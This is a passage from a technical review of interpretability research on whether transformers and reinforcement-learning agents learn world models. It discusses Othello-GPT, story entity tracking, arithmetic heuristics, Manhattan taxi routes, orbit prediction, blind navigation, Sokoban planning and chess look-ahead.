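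The closest these results come to a transition model is an encoding of which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues subtracted the vector for "flipped" at one such disc and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. The subtraction reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore uses information about a change, but only one that has already happened. A more direct test would be to look for representations of the boards that would follow from several available moves, and check whether editing them affected the network's choice among those moves.

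### Keeping track of a story

Early evidence from ordinary language often concerned stable facts. In 2023, for example, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that language models represented places and dates. The locations of cities don't change as a model processes a text, but each sentence of a story can change what is true, much as each move in Othello changes the board.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested this with short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. They asked 48 people and a range of language models where an object ended up. People choosing between answers were right 79% of the time, and did worse with more objects and places to follow. Models in the Pythia family improved from 54% with 70 million parameters to 90% with 12 billion, and reached human level at 410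 million. Two models with about 70 billion parameters made almost no mistakes at any level of difficulty.

Replacing the objects with invented words made little difference, so the models weren't relying only on where such objects usually are. But this evidence is behavioural, and a model might answer many of the questions by finding the last place the text connects with the object, without following anything else in the story.

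Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested whether models internally represent the state of a whole story. Their texts describe seven numbered boxes and then a series of changes in which objects are put in, removed or moved around. At the end, the model has to complete a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". If the model had built up the state of the boxes along the way, probes at the end should be able to locate every object. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes correctly located objects mentioned in the text less than 30% of the time, where chance was about 12%. Other probes, which only had to detect whether an object was in the box named in the final phrase, were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. The model seemed to gather information about a box only when it had to complete a phrase about that box.

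The history of Othello-GPT is a reason for caution here, because a probe with the wrong labels can miss an accurate encoding. Tang and colleagues have better evidence from the models' mistakes. They found that when a text says to remove an object, the activations at the object's name acquire a tag that makes the model less likely to name that object later. The tag doesn't depend on the box, but this never causes an error in the standard test because each object is in only one box.

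This predicts that the models will fail when the text removes an object from a box that does not contain it. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, nothing should change. In tests like this, CodeLlama-13B omitted the object from the box that still contained it 84% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 49% of the time. Erasing the tag corrected 66% of these failures in CodeLlama-13B and 59% in Llama-3.1-70B. The models therefore encode and use the tag, but it acts as a local rule for avoiding certain words and does not record what each box contains.

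Differences between the two tasks may explain why Othello-GPT computes a board while these models don't keep track of the boxes. In Othello, predicting all the legal moves usually depends on many squares, and the colours of the discs never appear in the input. In the box stories, the text names the objects, and the question concerns only one box. Tang and colleagues suspect that these explicit mentions reduce the pressure to update a state step by step. Models also do better at these tasks when they write out intermediate steps, which puts the changing state into the text, as the wasp in an earlier section stores a record of its visits on the leaves.

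### How a model finds what a character believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced one of these searches through Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model with 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee". If it is what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown". For the question about Carla, the search works as follows:

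1. The activations at each name come to include a marker of order. Carla is the second character, and the cup is the second object. These markers have their effect in layers 20 to 34.
2. At the word "coffee", the model combines the markers for Carla and the cup with a marker for coffee as the second drink. This happens by about layers 33 to 38.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies their markers to the end of the prompt. Attention uses them to find the drink with matching markers, and brings back "second drink" but not yet the word itself.
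4. The end of the prompt carries "second drink" through layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses it to find the second drink in the story and brings back "coffee".

Another test separates the last two steps. The researchers wrote a second story in which the characters appeared in the opposite order and the drinks were different, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied activations from the end of that prompt into the original run. The model answered "tea" when they copied activations after layer 56, and "beer" when they copied them between layers 34 and 52. "Beer" is wrong for both stories, but it is the expected answer if the copied activations carried "first drink" and the model then looked up the first drink in the original story.

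If the story adds that one character can see the other, the model uses another such search to account for this. Copying activations from a story in which the character could see what happened changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the correct drink. Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine exactly what information this search retrieves, because their stories had only two characters.

These experiments are strong evidence that the model encodes who did what with which object and uses that information to answer questions about beliefs. But the information is spread across the words of the story, and the model combines only the parts it needs. Because the whole text remains available, the model doesn't need a single internal state that lists what every character believes.

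In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how models from three families handle false beliefs. Their texts state, for example, that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red. They found a small set of directions in the activations that carries the colour for the answer, whether the question is about Anna's belief or the real cup. Edits trained to change answers about a belief were 89% to 95% as effective on answers about reality. A different set of directions, active where the question appears in the text, determines which of the two colours the model outputs. Swapping this second set could change the answer from the colour Anna believes to the real one without bringing in a colour from another story.

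The researchers found both sets by searching for edits that changed the output as desired, so success on the original task is weak evidence about what the directions represent. Other tasks provide better evidence. Some texts state a character's belief, while in others the model has to infer it from what the character saw. In the models that weren't further trained to follow instructions, edits trained on either kind of belief kept 74% to 97% of their full effect on the other. An edit that only forced a particular output in one kind of text would be unlikely to carry over so well. But the texts are short and contain the colour the model has to give, so finding the right answer takes much less computation than working out the colour of the disc on D5.

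## Whether the learned structure is one model or many local rules

Othello-GPT uses an encoding of the board, but this doesn't show how it computes the board from the moves. A programmer would write one short procedure that searches outward from each new disc in all eight directions and flips any opposing discs that the new disc has trapped. A network might instead learn many local rules, each correct for a few squares in certain situations. The difference matters most outside the training data, because the short procedure works in any position, while a collection of local rules may fail in positions that training gave the network no reason to cover.

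### Rules for particular squares

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) traces parts of this calculation through individual units. One unit in the second layer responds when the latest move was A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours", which means the discs there belong to the player who has just moved. An earlier unit suppresses this response if nobody played B4 before A4. The rule is a sensible guess because A4 is at the edge of the board, and a disc there often traps discs on B4 and C4 between itself and another on D4.

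The unit's rule is also sometimes wrong. Suppose B4, C4, D4 and E4 all belong to the player about to move, F4 is empty, and the opponent has played A4 to trap a disc on a diagonal. Nothing in the fourth row changes colour, but the rule still pushes the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 toward the wrong colour. Later layers usually correct such mistakes. The encoding of a square often swings between answers through the first five layers before it settles, as one would expect if the network were adding up many fallible rules. The unit also doesn't help with the same pattern in any other row.

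Other units compute which moves are legal from the state of the board. Othello has 1,036 arrangements of discs along a line that make some move legal, and jylin04 and colleagues found 610 units that detect small groups of these arrangements almost perfectly. Switching off such units in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5%, while the probabilities of other squares changed by only 0.03%. In the last layer, switching them off raised the move's probability by 15%, so those units suppress moves, perhaps to even out the probabilities of the legal ones. The small, specific effects in the middle layers fit the idea that each unit contributes a little. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses a collection of independent rules, but they did not rule out that it also uses one compact algorithm.

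A collection of local rules may be close to the best solution a transformer can learn, as one commenter on the post suggested. People update the board from the previous position after each move. Othello-GPT finishes encoding each board only in its later layers, and its early layers can't use those results when they process the next move, so it has to work out the whole position afresh in eight layers. Many of the rules could also be copies of one rule shifted across the board. In that case the collection would have a short description, even though the network stores each copy separately.

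Local rules can also coexist with an organised encoding of the whole situation. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps of solved Sudoku puzzles. The model encoded the grid by rows, columns and boxes, the groups that Sudoku's rules apply to, instead of cell by cell. Individual units in its last layer each detected when a particular cell had only one possible digit left, and promoted that digit.

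### Subtracting 68 from 226

Language models seem to rely heavily on local rules even for arithmetic, which has well-known general methods. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models that had learned arithmetic from ordinary text, including two versions of Llama 3. When the smaller Llama completes "226 − 68 =", one unit responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. Other units respond to patterns such as an even first number. If one of these raised the probability of answers ending in 8, it and the range unit would together favour 158, 168 and 178, and a few more rules would be enough to single out 158.

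About 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most of the correct answers. The researchers matched 91% of these units to types of rule that a person can recognise. When they switched off all the units of one type, accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. Several rules support each answer, so accuracy didn't collapse. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 25 most relevant units per layer for each problem reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage of training the researchers examined.

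*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports a more unified method in three language models, which represent each number as a point on a helix. One coordinate of the point grows with the number, while others repeat at regular intervals, as the number's last digit does. Middle layers combine the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum, and later layers use it to produce the answer. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters fitted the activations better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

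Both accounts may partly describe the same units. A unit that reads one stretch of the helix would respond only to sums within a certain range, and one that reads a repeating part might respond to every tenth sum. Researchers who sort units by when they respond would list these as separate rules. Nikankin and colleagues regard repeating features as only part of the mechanism, and they studied all four basic operations, not just addition. They also caution that their models treat a number like 226 as one symbol, which rules out the digit-by-digit method taught in schools. Arithmetic doesn't test whether a network tracks a hidden state, because the prompt contains both numbers in the problem. But it does show that a network can learn many partial solutions to a task that has a short general one.

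### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, looked for the failures that a patchwork of rules might cause. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each consisting of an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-east. The transformers received only the routes, not the street network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 links. The three sets of routes were shortest paths, shortest paths under varying traffic, and random walks. The transformer trained on shortest paths found the shortest path for 97% of new origin-destination pairs.

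All three transformers almost always ranked a legal turn first, but that is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues devised a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, even if someone gets four in a row. If the columns are 1,000 discs tall, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

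Better tests come from a theorem that Myhill and Nerode proved in the 1950s. It implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. Suppose one taxi drives a block north and then a block east, another drives east and then north, and both reach the same corner with the same destination. The same routes are then open to both. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state, samples 30 complete continuations from the transformer after one, and checks whether it gives every turn in them a probability above 1% after the other. The pair fails if any turn does not meet that threshold. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the transformer identifies continuations that are possible after only one of them.

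| Result | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinguishing continuations recognised | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced at random | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced by the transformer's least likely legal turn | 0% | 0% | 51% |

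The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each transformer's directions, adding a false street only when no real one fitted. The random-walk transformer's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they instead inserted random errors into correct routes, at the same rate as the transformer's errors, the map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City."

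For the two transformers trained on shortest paths, the evidence against a single model is strong, since replacing one turn in ten ruined nearly every route. The random-walk transformer is harder to judge because its low compression score, 0.50, comes from a very strict test. If each continuation had 30 turns, a transformer that wrongly rejected one turn in a thousand, with independent errors, would pass all 900 checks only 41% of the time. With one-turn continuations, the random-walk transformer scored 100%.

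The same tests gave a very different result for Othello. The network trained on random games, the main subject of the earlier probing studies, scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction, and it kept producing legal games when the researchers forced it to make other moves. The network trained on championship games scored zero on compression. When the researchers replaced one move in ten at random, only 5% of its games stayed legal.

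### From orbits to forces

A network might behave consistently on its training task and still be unable to use what it learned for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines how trained networks generalise from small amounts of data from new tasks. If a network has learned how a world works, it should more easily learn new tasks that depend on the same facts.

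Their main example follows the history of astronomy. Kepler could predict where planets would go, and Newton later explained their orbits with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted the planets' positions with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on planets in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, but it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

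In a larger test, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the transformer's force predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two bodies' masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

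For Othello, the researchers assigned each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on 100 labelled move lists. A network that extrapolates from the board should give the same answer for different move orders that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one without that earlier training scored 0.71. The networks already trained on Othello also tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network to output the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one.

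Other results in the study show more transfer. The Othello-trained transformer learned to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one, and whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board with 96.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5%. Predicting moves had therefore taught it something about the board that it could use for other tasks. Assigning a random label to each whole position may be an unfair test, because a network that encodes the board square by square will give similar answers for similar boards, but this doesn't explain why the transformer gave different answers for identical boards.

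### Orreries and epicycles

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell draws the sceptical conclusion from this research in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025). She expects a world model to capture causes, to be abstract or compressed instead of a large set of statistical associations, and to let the agent answer relevant questions without much work. Her example is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system in which anyone can turn a handle and see where the planets will be. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted well where to look in the sky, but it did so by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' paths. It was bad at predicting distances. Teoh and colleagues mention that it implied the Moon was sometimes twice as close to the Earth as at other times.

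Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT uses its encoding of the board. She and her collaborators tried to refute the linear-probe result and failed. But if the network computes the board with a collection of local rules, she thinks it resembles epicycles more than an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system), because those rules would be hard to adapt to a ten-by-ten board. She suspects that such collections of rules also cause some of the remaining brittleness in language models. People probably use both rules and abstract models, but their limited memory, speed and energy may force them to abstract, whereas a large network has room for an enormous number of rules. She concludes that claims of abstract world models in language models are "not yet supported by strong evidence."

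Whether many local rules can count as a world model depends largely on whether a model has to be compact. A network could compute an accurate board from thousands of rules and then use that board for every decision. The random-game Othello network seems to do this, and it passed the compression and distinction tests almost perfectly. Its rules may make it hard to adapt to a larger board, but they didn't make it incoherent on the board it was trained on. Mitchell's criteria of abstraction and efficiency concern how a network computes its encoding. A network can fail them and still meet definitions of a world model that require only that it represent the state accurately and use that representation.

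### The map inside the taxi network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate street map in the activations of the taxi study's random-walk transformer. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average. The resulting vectors identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

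They then tested whether the transformer used these vectors. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination but in different directions. While the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's vector from the activations and added the other's. In 93% of 200 such tests, the transformer chose the move that would have been right from the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and random intersection vectors produced that move 8% of the time.

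The transformer also encodes where the streets lead. The researchers trained a linear probe for each direction to predict, from the current activations, which intersection a move that way would reach. The probes were right for 89% of legal moves at intersections not used to train them. This is closer to a transition model than anything in the Othello studies, which tested only encodings of the present board and of the discs just flipped. But the edits changed the taxi's current position, so they don't show that the transformer uses the next position to select a turn.

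According to Beckmann and colleagues, the failures occur because the transformer loses track of its position. It has vectors for about 4,500 intersections, but most of their variation fits into 244 of its 1,600 dimensions, so they overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the vector for the true position weakens, and one for another intersection can become stronger. The transformer may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the true one. Such rides were rare in training but much more common in the map reconstruction and the detours. Once the transformer loses track of its position, it can make several related errors in a row, whereas the comparison used isolated random errors. This may also explain why the random errors did so much less damage to the reconstructed map.

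The compression failures have a similar explanation. In all 146 pairs of routes that the researchers inspected, the activations identified the same corner after both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the routes fixed cut the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the activations still identified the correct corner after both routes in 99.8% of cases. The score therefore depended heavily on how hard the rest of the ride was, which made it a poor measure of whether the transformer represented both routes as ending at the same corner.

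As a final check, the researchers added the vector for the true position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the success rate with detours from 63% to 72%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support the explanation, but the transformer still failed almost a third of the compression tests. The edit may have left some interference in place, or the transformer may have other faults.

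The original conclusion is much better supported for the transformers trained on shortest paths. Their activations identified the position reliably at only 13% of intersections, or 17% with varying traffic. The 2024 study's linear probes had read the position correctly over 90% of the time, but that figure is an average over rides, whereas this measure counts each intersection separately. Even these transformers had part of a model, since they encoded the direction of the destination, and editing that direction steered the taxi to within about 25 degrees of the new one. Encoding the direction without an accurate map may be enough for ordinary routes but not for detours.

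### Ellipses instead of forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offered a similar reply to the orbit study in *From Kepler to Newton*. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each a separate symbol, so the transformer initially had no information about which intervals were neighbours. After training, a linear function could recover the coordinates from the symbols' vectors only roughly (*R*² = 0.86). Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from imprecise positions. But the original transformer predicted positions very accurately, so it must have recovered finer information somewhere, and the choice of symbols can't be the whole explanation.

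Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates and adding noise to the past positions. With 100 past positions as input, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, with an *R*² of about 0.998, but the force less well, at about 0.9. With only two, they recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an *R*² of about 0.999 for the force. The transformer with the longer history made better predictions. It seems to have learned a coherent model of its world, but one based on Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's forces, so it would have failed a test designed to detect forces.

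The result for forces is less impressive than it looks. Acceleration is roughly the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one, divided by the square of the time step, so a network that accurately predicts the next position from the other two has almost everything it needs to compute the force by subtraction. Liu and colleagues made no edits, so they didn't show that the transformers use these quantities. They also didn't repeat the test of learning a new task from a few examples, which was the original study's main evidence.

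### Larger and differently trained networks

Small networks trained on one kind of data may be a poor guide to large language models, which learn from far more varied text. These studies contain little evidence on large models, and that evidence is somewhat old. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, which measures whether a model treats two sets of clues the same way when they leave the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other.

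The 2025 study gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them. The models had to fill in the other values, and most of their answers were poor. The prompt described the orbit but didn't tell them that the values were forces. All three models can state Newton's law when asked, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied. Much stronger models have appeared since, and these results are weak evidence about how they would perform.

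Within the taxi task, size mattered less than the training data. A 384-dimension transformer trained on random walks produced more legal rides than a 1,600-dimension one, lost track of its position a third as often, and succeeded on 77.5% of the detour tests, compared with 63%. Their compression scores were the same. Adding the next-latent objective of Teoh and colleagues to the small transformer raised probes' success at reading the streets from 82% to 95%, but raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.56.

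Training a network to predict several steps ahead can also help, but the network may learn links that don't exist. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, a simple linear model trained to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the nonexistent link from A to D. They reduced such shortcuts by also training the network's predicted internal states to match the states it actually reaches, and report improvements on the taxi task.

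### How to tell the two readings apart

A network could compute its state by local rules and still base all its outputs on that state, so the two properties need separate tests. Editing a single encoded fact can test whether the outputs share a state. If they do, the edit should change every output that depends on that fact and leave the others alone, as it largely did in Othello. In arithmetic, researchers could change the encoded first number from 226 to 236, then check whether the model's answers to a subtraction, a comparison and a question about the number's last digit are all correct for 236.

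Tests that compare histories leading to the same state need to control for difficulty. Researchers could compare the network's outputs over the same number of turns after each history, report the share of turns on which they differ, and check separately whether the network has identified the current position. If the network treats the two histories as different states, its outputs should differ soon after the histories meet. If it identifies the shared state but later loses track of the position, they should differ mainly on long or unusual continuations.

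A test of transfer needs a new task that depends on facts the old task didn't directly reward. Two Othello boards can allow the same moves but have discs of different colours, so a network that has kept only what it needs for legal moves would confuse them. Researchers could use a few examples to train the network to report the colour of a disc that differs between such boards, and compare it with an untrained network of the same design. If the network failed, they would still need to check it with probes, because it may encode a fact without learning to use it during a short period of further training.

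None of these tests would show whether Othello-GPT flips discs by one procedure or by thousands of rules, since both can produce the same board. To distinguish them, researchers could remove from the training data every game in which a disc on A4 traps others along the fourth row, while keeping games with the same pattern in other rows. A network with a general procedure should still flip the discs correctly in the missing case, while one with a separate rule for each row should leave them unflipped and then predict the wrong legal moves. The earlier experiment that removed every game beginning with C5 didn't test this, because the remaining games still contained trapped discs in every part of the board.

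## Whether agents trained only on reward build maps and plans

Othello-GPT learned to predict moves, so its training directly favoured information about the game. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward based on how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. A model-free agent learns this way without being given a model of its surroundings or trained to predict them. Many such agents learn to estimate their future reward, but that estimate is a single number. If a model-free agent still develops a map or a plan, the most likely reason is that the task required one.

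The theorem that general agents contain a transition model also covers model-free agents. Letcher and Fellows (2026) prove in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that if an agent has trained on enough different rewards, its estimates of future reward determine the transition model. The agents below had narrower training, so researchers had to look inside them.

### Finding the way without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start, in a simulated copy of a real house. The agents received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, with no vision, hearing or touch. At each step an agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees or stop, and it had 2,000 steps to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal.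 Its network was an ordinary recurrent network with no part designed for mapping.

In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time, but without memory they almost never did. The agents always have access to their own position and the goal's, so only the walls are hidden, and they can find those only by walking into them. They have no collision sensor, but a linear probe on their activations detected with 98% accuracy whether the last step had hit something.

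The agents spent most of their time following walls, which by itself takes little memory. Under a classic rule called the Bug algorithm, an agent heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it meets. The researchers compared the two on path efficiency, where 100% means always taking the shortest path. The trained agents scored 62.9%, while an agent using the Bug algorithm scored only 46%, even when it was given the better direction to turn at each wall.

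To find out how far back memory mattered, the researchers limited the agents to their most recent observations. Performance kept improving until the limit reached about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. The figure is rough because the agents had not trained under such limits. But agents trained with a 256-step limit, the longest the researchers could manage, also did worse than agents with no limit.

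A separate network then drew a floor plan from each agent's final memory. The plans' overlap with the real open space averaged 32.5%, against 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network. The plans were crude, and the drawing network supplied part of them from what it had learned about houses. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the drawing network often added a parallel one, as in a corridor.

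In one experiment, the researchers copied a blind agent's final memory into a second blind agent, which they had trained to use such memories, and sent it on the same trip. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with the first agent's 62.9%. Only part of the gain came from the memory, because second agents given an empty memory, or one from an untrained network, were just 13 points less efficient than those given the first agent's memory. The memory helped just as much on the return trip. Second agents skipped the first agent's detours and sometimes cut across areas it had never entered.

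These results are good evidence of a state representation, since the memory contains facts about the house that the current input lacks. The memory may also amount to part of a transition model, because an agent that knows where it is and where the walls are could predict which steps will succeed. But no experiment tested whether the first agent makes such predictions. Its memory might instead hold a record of its route and collisions, which the second agent learned to smooth out. On trips where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average only 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first one's, little more than one step. That fits this explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because an average over the whole path can hide larger shortcuts.

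The reward also gave the agents information about the walls during training, because at each step it measured progress along the shortest walkable path. But the agents received no reward in the test houses and had to discover those layouts themselves.

Two variations suggest why the memory was necessary. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest routes, succeeding every time in that house and never in a new one. Because the layout no longer varied, fixed weights could store the right response to each position. The researchers also examined agents with a depth camera, which can see the walls and so have less need to remember them, as Brooks would have predicted. An untrained network's memory gave a slightly better floor plan than a trained agent's by one measure, and a worse one by another.

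### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The player sees the whole board and has one fixed goal, so an agent doesn't need to remember anything. But working out the best action is hard, and planning is one way to do it.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. Each of the three layers in its recurrent network is laid out like the board, with 32 values per square, and the network updates these values three times before every action. The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

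For each square, they looked for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. Linear probes that used only the network's values at one square predicted both much better than probes that used the board itself. When drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

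These routes took shape over successive updates, often several at once, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples a short route turned out to be blocked and a longer one replaced it, which is the main evidence in this study that the agent evaluates its plans. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, giving it 15 extra updates, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour steadily improved. During training, extra time began to help the agent solve more puzzles at about the stage when the probes began to work well.

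To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for these vectors and for random vectors of similar size.

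| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors did surprisingly well in most columns, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can push the agent off it. That explanation fits the third-layer box result least well.

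Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a network of the same design builds its routes. They found that individual values at each square directly encode future moves. One of them, for instance, is high wherever a box will later move right. Suppose a box has to travel several squares to the right to reach its target:

1. The network switches on "right" at the box and next to the target.
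2. One set of weights extends the forward segment by a square, and another extends the backward segment, until they meet.
3. If a wall is in the way, the network puts a negative value there. The same weights carry it back along the segment and erase the route, so another can replace it.
4. If two routes for a box remain, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

Erasing what these route values had carried over from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the remaining values cut it by 10.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues also report that the share rises by 4.7% if the network processes the first view ten times before acting.

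This is strong evidence of a plan. The researchers also describe the weights as "some components of a transition model", because the weights encode that a push to the right moves a box one square right and that walls block it. The method also doesn't depend on particular positions. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but after the researchers multiplied the extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

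A process simpler than full simulation could still produce these results. The network may connect boxes to targets by spreading activity along open squares, without encoding the whole board as it would look several pushes later. The designers also gave it a grid of values that matched the board and made it apply the same weights at every square, so it didn't have to discover that the rules are the same everywhere. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an agent of any design would learn to plan in any environment.

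*Looped Actor* (2026) describes a newer Sokoban agent that runs the same layers repeatedly before each action. Extra loops raised a probe's accuracy from 30% to 45% on the fourth push ahead, but only from 27% to 30% on the sixteenth. Chance is about 6%, and a probe on the input reached 16%. The agent therefore represents the distant part of its plan, but vaguely, and most of the extra computation goes into the next few pushes.

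### A chess network's next move

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero, without the program's usual search through possible continuations. This network is a less pure test than the Sokoban agent because it learned to copy the results of searches by an earlier version. Its training targets therefore already reflected looking ahead, even though it never had to output a later move.

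In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network encodes the rook move before choosing the knight move, its activations for h4 should affect that choice. The researchers replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this in the tenth layer at the destination of the player's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing it at the most sensitive other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered them by only 0.55.

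A single attention link often carries this information from the later move's destination to the first move's destination. Removing that one link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

The network therefore encodes and uses at least one step of a plan in these positions. They were 22,500 puzzles, chosen because each had one best line and because this network solved them and a weaker network didn't. Some attention heads follow the moves of one type of piece. Blocking them at the later move's destination hurt performance, so the network also seems to use information about what the piece could do from there. This information is a small part of a transition model, although the designers had already labelled each square with the squares a piece could reach from it. The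 network might still be recognising a familiar mating pattern that involves both squares, rather than working through the moves in order.

Later work makes it less likely that the network relies on a single memorised pattern. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) finds that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this behaviour varies greatly between positions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports parallel reasoning.

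A network can encode a correct plan and still choose a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers favoured the right move but its final output did not. The later moves of the solution were still encoded and still affected the output. Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers tend to favour safer play, a learned preference that suits ordinary games but overrode the look-ahead here. Steering the activations against that preference recovered 71.7% of the solutions. The search that produces the training targets would have put 93.1% of the weight on the correct move, so the training method did not cause the errors.

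### Going right instead of getting the coin

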